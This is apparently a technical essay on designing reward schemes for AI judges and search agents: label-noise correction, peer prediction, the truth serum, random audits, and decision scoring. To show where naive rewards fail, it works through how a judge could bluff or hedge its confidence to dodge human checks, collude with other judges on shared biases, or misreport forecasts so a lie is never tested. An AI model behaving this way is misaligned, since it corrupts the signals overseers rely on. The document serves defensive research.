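A reward can't teach a model to search if the model has no chance to search during training. In another run, the team trained the same model with an earlier method, OpenForecaster, which supplies a fixed set of passages instead of letting the model search. Its reward gives correctness twice the weight of the Brier penalty, which in theory should strongly encourage work. When this version later had search tools, it made 8.3 calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its Brier score was worse than the untrained model's on the first set of events (0.765) and better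 on the second (0.583). The training questions also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being able to search during training.

The same applies to judges that only read a transcript. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer screens, says these judges often struggle with borderline cases. It describes a system called ProRe, which lets the judge run checks in the live environment, and says this makes rewards more precise.

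### Paying for the evidence itself

If ordinary rewards give a judge too little incentive to investigate, a developer can reward investigation directly. The judge might then earn this reward without learning anything, for example by running pointless searches. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) avoid this in *EchoSpec* by giving the reward for finding particular documents.

They first tested search agents on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers added up to eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to the collection, leaving the original source in place. The table shows how often versions of Qwen2.5-7B found that source, on questions that each version had answered correctly without the false copies:

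| Training | One false copy | Three | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 26.3% | 20.1% |
| Correctness only | 72.0% | 42.7% | 31.2% |
| Abstention allowed, errors penalized | 65.4% | 31.7% | 22.1% |

With eight copies, the agents repeated the false claim in 25–34% of cases when they had found the source, and in 70–85% when they hadn't. Their main weakness was stopping too early, and the correctness reward reduced this more than the reward that allowed abstention did. The three versions were tested on somewhat different questions, so the comparison is rough. The correctness reward also had its usual side effect of making models abstain less. When the researchers deleted the source, the untrained model abstained 47% of the time, while the models trained for correctness abstained just 3–14% of the time.

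Yang and colleagues then designed a reward that treats avoidable and unavoidable ignorance differently:

- A right answer earns 1 if the agent found the source, and less if it didn't.
- Abstaining earns 1 if the source is missing from the collection, and 0 if it is there.
- A wrong answer loses a fixed penalty.
- Finding the source earns a bonus, and so does finding the articles that lead to it, whatever the agent then answers.

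The bonus doesn't distort the final report, because once the agent has finished searching, it gets the same bonus whether it answers or abstains. This would also be true if the reward included a Brier penalty. The reward for abstaining needs more care. If the source is missing in 30% of the training cases, an agent that always abstains without searching gets an average reward of 0.3, so the reward for searching and answering must be clearly higher.

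The trained agent found the source among eight false copies in only 26–27% of runs, though this was nearly four times as often as before. It followed the false claim in about 30% of the cases it had previously got right. The improvement can't be credited to the bonus alone, because the team had first trained the agent on examples of persistent searching. Such examples may be necessary if a model rarely keeps searching on its own.

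This method requires training cases in which the developer knows which document settles the question. *EG-GRPO* (2026) instead uses a language model to identify the search steps that found supporting evidence, and rewards those steps. In a check of 67 claims from ten searches, the model agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time about whether the evidence supported a claim. That result is encouraging, though the sample is small. However, an agent trained this way is also rewarded for finding material that the model mistakes for evidence.

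## What if the verdict cannot be checked, or the judge influences whether it is?

A proper score teaches a judge to predict the reference label, whether or not the label is true. Suppose a labeller marks answers as correct or incorrect and gets a random 10% of them the wrong way round. A judge that is 90% sure of its verdict will then match the label in two ways. Either the verdict is right and the label is sound, or the verdict is wrong and the label is wrong too:

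0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Under the Brier or log score, the judge does best by stating 0.82. For any belief q and flip rate e, the best report is

r = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q

With a flip rate of 10%, even a judge that is certain should say 0.90. A developer who accepts only verdicts with confidence of at least 0.95 would then accept none. (This assumes that each case has a right label to flip, unlike cases where experts really disagree.)

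Random label flips don't change the verdict if they are equally likely in both directions, because the chance of a "correct" label (r) is above 0.5 whenever the chance that the answer is correct (q) is too. Errors that are more common in one direction can change the verdict. If the labeller never rejects a correct answer but passes 30% of incorrect ones, an answer with a 40% chance of being correct has a 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58% chance of being labelled "correct", so the judge learns to approve it.

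Training can improve a model's accuracy even when many of the reference answers are wrong. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced the right answers to some training problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. Corrupting up to 30% of the problems did little harm in most settings. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% corrupted, while Llama models got worse once 50% were corrupted. But these models didn't state their confidence, and by the formula above, random flips distort an honest judge's confidence at any noise level.

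### Correcting for a known error rate

If the developer knows the flip rate e, the simplest remedy is to convert the judge's reported confidence r after training, using q = (r − e)/(1 − 2e). With a flip rate of 0.1, this turns 0.82 back into 0.90.

The alternative is to correct the score itself, as Liu and Chen (2018) do in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*. Let p be the judge's stated probability that an answer is correct, and S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) its scores if the answer is correct or incorrect. Let e₁ be the chance that the labeller rejects a correct answer and e₀ the chance that the labeller passes an incorrect one. The corrected scores are

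Label "correct": [(1 − e₀) × S(p, 1) − e₁ × S(p, 0)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

Label "incorrect": [(1 − e₁) × S(p, 0) − e₀ × S(p, 1)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

If the answer is correct, the judge gets the first score with probability 1 − e₁ and the second with probability e₁. On average, the S(p, 0) terms cancel and S(p, 1) remains. If the answer is incorrect, the S(p, 1) terms cancel and S(p, 0) remains. In both cases, the judge's average score is the same as it would be with perfect labels.

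If labels have a 10% error rate in each direction, a judge that states 0.90 has a corrected Brier penalty of −0.09 when the label is "correct" and 0.91 when it is "incorrect". If its true belief is 0.90, its average penalty is 0.82 × (−0.09) + 0.18 × 0.91 = 0.09, the same as with perfect labels. Stating 0.82 would now raise its average penalty to 0.096.

The correction makes each score noisier. For this judge, a 10% label error rate makes the variance 2.6 times as high as with perfect labels, and a 30% rate makes it 16 times as high. The developer needs proportionally more cases to get the same precision. At 50%, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

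Experts can estimate the error rates by rechecking a sample of labels. Liu and Chen also show how to estimate them from agreement among three labellers. Suppose 60% of answers are correct and each labeller independently mislabels 10% of answers, whether correct or not. Any one labeller then passes 58% of answers, any two both pass 49%, and all three pass 43.8%. Only one set of error rates fits these figures, provided the developer knows whether more or less than half of the answers are correct. Otherwise, the developer can't distinguish honest labelling from every labeller inverting their labels. *Replication Markets* (2020) used surrogate scoring for forecasts about whether research findings would replicate, since many of those questions would never be resolved.

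### Errors that the judge and the labeller share

The correction assumes that the labeller's errors have nothing to do with the judge's. That is doubtful when both are language models, or when the same confident but flawed argument fools them both. Suppose a judge and a labeller are each right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Whenever both are wrong, the verdict matches the label and looks right:

| Cases where both are wrong | Verdicts that match the label | Accuracy implied by the correction | True accuracy |
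|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent errors) | 82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.125 | 0.90 |

The implied accuracy in the last row is impossible, which would at least alert the developer. In the middle row, the developer can't tell from verdicts and labels alone that anything is wrong, because a perfect judge with independent label errors would also match 90 labels. The correction makes the estimate worse in that row, since the uncorrected 0.90 happened to be right.

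Agreement among three labellers doesn't help if they share mistakes. Labellers who always make the same errors always agree, so their estimated error rate is zero. The developer needs some grades from a source that makes different mistakes, such as a test run of the code or an expert who hasn't seen the verdict.

### Paying judges to predict each other

When there are no labels, the simplest substitute is to sample several responses and reward the ones that agree with the majority. Rahman and colleagues found that this helped only models specialized in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a similar collapse, in which the model wrote near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. Its reward jumped because identical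 answers always agree. This kind of reward can also do less obvious harm. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), it strengthens whatever answer the model already prefers, and if that answer is wrong, the right one can disappear from the samples early in training.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a subtler payment in 2005, called peer prediction. It treats one judge's report as a forecast of another judge's report and scores the forecast with a proper rule. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and two judges each form the right impression 80% of the time, independently. A judge that thinks an answer is correct should expect the other to think so too with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it thinks the answer is incorrect, that probability is 0.32. The developer converts each report into 0.68 or 0.32 and pays 1 minus the squared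 error against the other judge's report. The first judge's average payment is:

| First judge's policy | Other judge is honest | Other judge always says "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Always says "correct" | 0.72 | 0.90 |

If one judge is honest, the other earns the most by being honest too, even though nobody knows which answers are correct. But if both judges always say "correct", neither gains by changing, and both earn more than two honest judges do. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes this weakness, and also that the method can't reward honesty unless the two judges' impressions are related. The developer must also know the judges' accuracy and the share of correct answers to work out the 0.68.

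Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) removes that last requirement. Each judge gives a verdict and predicts what share of the group will give each verdict. A verdict earns

ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric average of the group's predictions. A second payment rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of judges notice a subtle flaw in a proof, and everyone had predicted 10%. The verdict "flawed" earns ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10, while "sound" earns ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25, although it is the majority view. The idea is that a judge that notices the flaw should treat its own impression as evidence that others will notice it too. It therefore expects its honest verdict to be more common than the group predicts.

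If all the judges give the same verdict and predict that they will, the ratio is 1 and everyone earns 0. This makes the truth serum safer than a reward for agreement, but a group that inverts every verdict still earns as much as an honest one.

A third approach pays for a relationship between two judges' verdicts over many cases. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) states its key requirement: unrelated reports must earn zero on average. A payment devised by Yuqing Kong meets it by counting how often the judges agree and disagree. Take the two judges with 80% accuracy and 100 answers. On average, both say "correct" 34 times, both say "incorrect" 34 times, and they disagree 16 times in each direction. The score is the determinant of this table, 34 × 34 − 16 × 16 = 900. If one judge always says "correct", the score is 0. (The full payment multiplies the scores from two separate batches,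 so that it isn't negative on average.)

But the judges can still agree about the wrong thing. Suppose half of the answers are long, and both judges call every long answer "correct" and every short one "incorrect". They never disagree, and their score is 50 × 50 = 2,500, far more than for honest judging. Robertson and Koyejo (2025) acknowledge in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* that such payments can fail when participants add shared but unhelpful material. Language models often have the same biases, including a preference for longer answers, so two judges could reach this outcome without communicating.

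### Do these payments work on language models?

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the truth serum as a GRPO reward to train SmolLM3-3B on 800 true-or-false questions in which the user pressed an opinion. The model answered each question 64 times and each time predicted how many people would say "true". On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training with the correct answers did about as well.

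This is a good result for a method without labels, but the problem was favourable, because the model often had the right answer and gave in to the user. The reward is meant to bring out the model's own belief and can't correct a wrong one. The team also ran each version only once, and two runs collapsed onto a single answer. The reward can encourage such a collapse while the model's predictions lag behind, because the increasingly common answer is still more common than predicted. Once the model predicts unanimity, the shared answer earns no reward.

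Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, applied the determinant payment directly to judges. Three models of about 7 billion parameters judged a fourth model's answers and adjusted their verdicts over ten rounds to raise their payments. Their majority vote was right on 70.7% of questions in the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative. Each judge ended above 68%, while the best had started at 63%, so the improvement can't come only from weaker judges moving towards the strongest one. On GPQA, a set of very hard four-option science questions, accuracy reached only 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues assume that the judges' errors are independent because the models run separately, but separate models can still learn the same mistakes from similar data.

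Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a small "expert" model predict another model's answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to deceive, then trained it on pairs of answers ranked by this score. Training with an expert of 135 million parameters recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model rate the answers directly.

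How well the method works depends heavily on the expert and the subject. In a test with ordinary models, the scores' correlation with correctness was 0.19 for an expert with 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. Direct ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge did better than either, at 0.24. Across topics, average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge. The method was also vulnerable to collusion. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive.

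Robertson and Koyejo ask the judge whether two responses draw on the same source, such as the same document, instead of asking which response is better. When they manipulated the responses to fool the judge, its answers to this question still separated faithful from problematic responses with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for questions about quality.

None of these experiments tested whether a judge's stated confidence matched its accuracy. A developer who can get even a few hundred trustworthy labels can use them to calibrate judges more directly. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) used 175 labelled pairs to combine 38 judges, and got better probabilities from all 38 than from the five most accurate. In theory, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because labels show that its verdicts should be reversed, which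 peer payments can't reveal.

### When people check only the doubtful cases

Sending only the doubtful verdicts to people makes good use of their time, but it becomes a problem when the developer trains the judge on the resulting grades, because nobody grades the confident errors. Suppose people check every verdict below 0.9 confidence and none above. The judge's incentive then depends on how the developer scores unchecked verdicts:

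- If they count as right, the judge should always claim certainty.
- If they earn 0 under a Brier penalty, a judge with a belief of 0.60 expects −0.24 for honesty and 0 for stating 0.95, so it should bluff.
- If they earn 0 under the joint reward (correctness minus the Brier penalty), a judge with a belief of 0.95 earns 0 for honesty and about 0.90 on average for stating 0.89. It should hedge to make sure that someone checks it.

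The cleanest solution is to choose at random which cases to check, before the judge reports anything, and to train only on those. With GRPO, one label is then enough to grade every response to the same case.

Developers who want to keep checking doubtful cases more often can audit verdicts at random and reweight the scores. Each verdict must have a known, nonzero chance of being checked, which may depend on the judge's stated confidence. The developer divides each checked verdict's score by that chance and gives unchecked verdicts 0. If people check 10% of confident verdicts, for example, the developer multiplies the score of each checked one by ten. For a score S and a checking chance a, the average score is a × S/a = S, so the judge has the same incentive as if people checked every verdict.

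For an honest judge with a belief of 0.95, checking 10% of verdicts makes the variance of the reweighted Brier penalty about 10.5 times as high as checking every verdict. The developer therefore needs about 10.5 times as many cases for the same precision, but only 5% more human checks. These figures assume that the developer reweights the penalty itself, which is close to zero for most verdicts. Reweighting 1 minus the penalty gives the same incentive but makes the variance 222 times as high as checking every verdict.

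Two common training steps can undo the reweighting. The first is a cap on large rewards. If the developer limits the weight to 5 when it should be 10, confident verdicts face only half the intended penalty. A judge with a belief of 0.60 then expects a penalty of 0.24 for honestly stating 0.60 but only 0.165 for stating 0.90. The second is GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. If all the responses to a case have the same weight, the division cancels that weight, so the developer should leave out the division or apply the weight afterwards.

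### When the report changes the outcome

Audits also assume that the judge can't influence the person who checks it. Suppose an independent reviewer would agree with a verdict 60% of the time, but half of reviewers accept it whenever they see a confidence of 0.99. The verdict then matches the reviewer's label 80% of the time. Stating 0.99 has a lower expected Brier penalty (0.196) than honestly stating 0.60 (0.24). Hiding the verdict and the confidence from reviewers removes this incentive to overstate confidence.

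The judge's influence is harder to avoid when its report decides what happens next. Suppose a company has two draft replies to a customer, and the judge reports the probability that each would solve the problem. The company sends the reply with the higher probability and learns only whether that one worked. The judge believes that reply A has a 60% chance and reply B a 10% chance. If it reports those figures, the company sends A, and the judge's expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If it instead reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the company sends B, which the judge expects to fail. The company can't discover that the figure for A was a lie, because it never sends A, and the judge's expected penalty is only 0.09.

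*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that an ordinary proper score no longer makes honesty the best strategy because the company tests only one of the two forecasts. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved a stronger result in 2010, which *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) restates. If the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule gives the right incentive. A symmetric rule, such as the Brier score, treats a confident forecast of failure just like a confident forecast of success.

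The joint reward is asymmetric because it also rewards success. If the company adds 1 to the judge's score when the reply works, an honest judge expects a score of 0.6² = 0.36 from sending A and 0.1² = 0.01 from sending B. It should therefore recommend A and state A's chances honestly. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied this kind of problem in *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), in which an expert recommends an option and predicts its result. The reward still doesn't make the judge honest about B, since any figure below 60% for B leads to the same decision.

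The company can get honest figures for both replies by sometimes sending the one that looks worse and reweighting the scores, as with audits. If it sends that reply 5% of the time, it multiplies the reply's score by 20. In this example, the company would solve 2.5 fewer problems per 100 customers.

*Joint Scoring Rules* avoids that sacrifice by having two predictors compete, so that one's gain is the other's loss. The decision-maker takes the option with the highest probability that either predictor states. An easily predicted failure helps both predictors equally, so neither gains by steering towards it, and in any equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best option. This result is theoretical and doesn't show that two trained judges would reach such an equilibrium.

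A judge trained on stored cases with labels for both replies can't affect those labels, so it has no incentive to try to influence them. That incentive appears when a developer keeps training the judge on the results of its own decisions.
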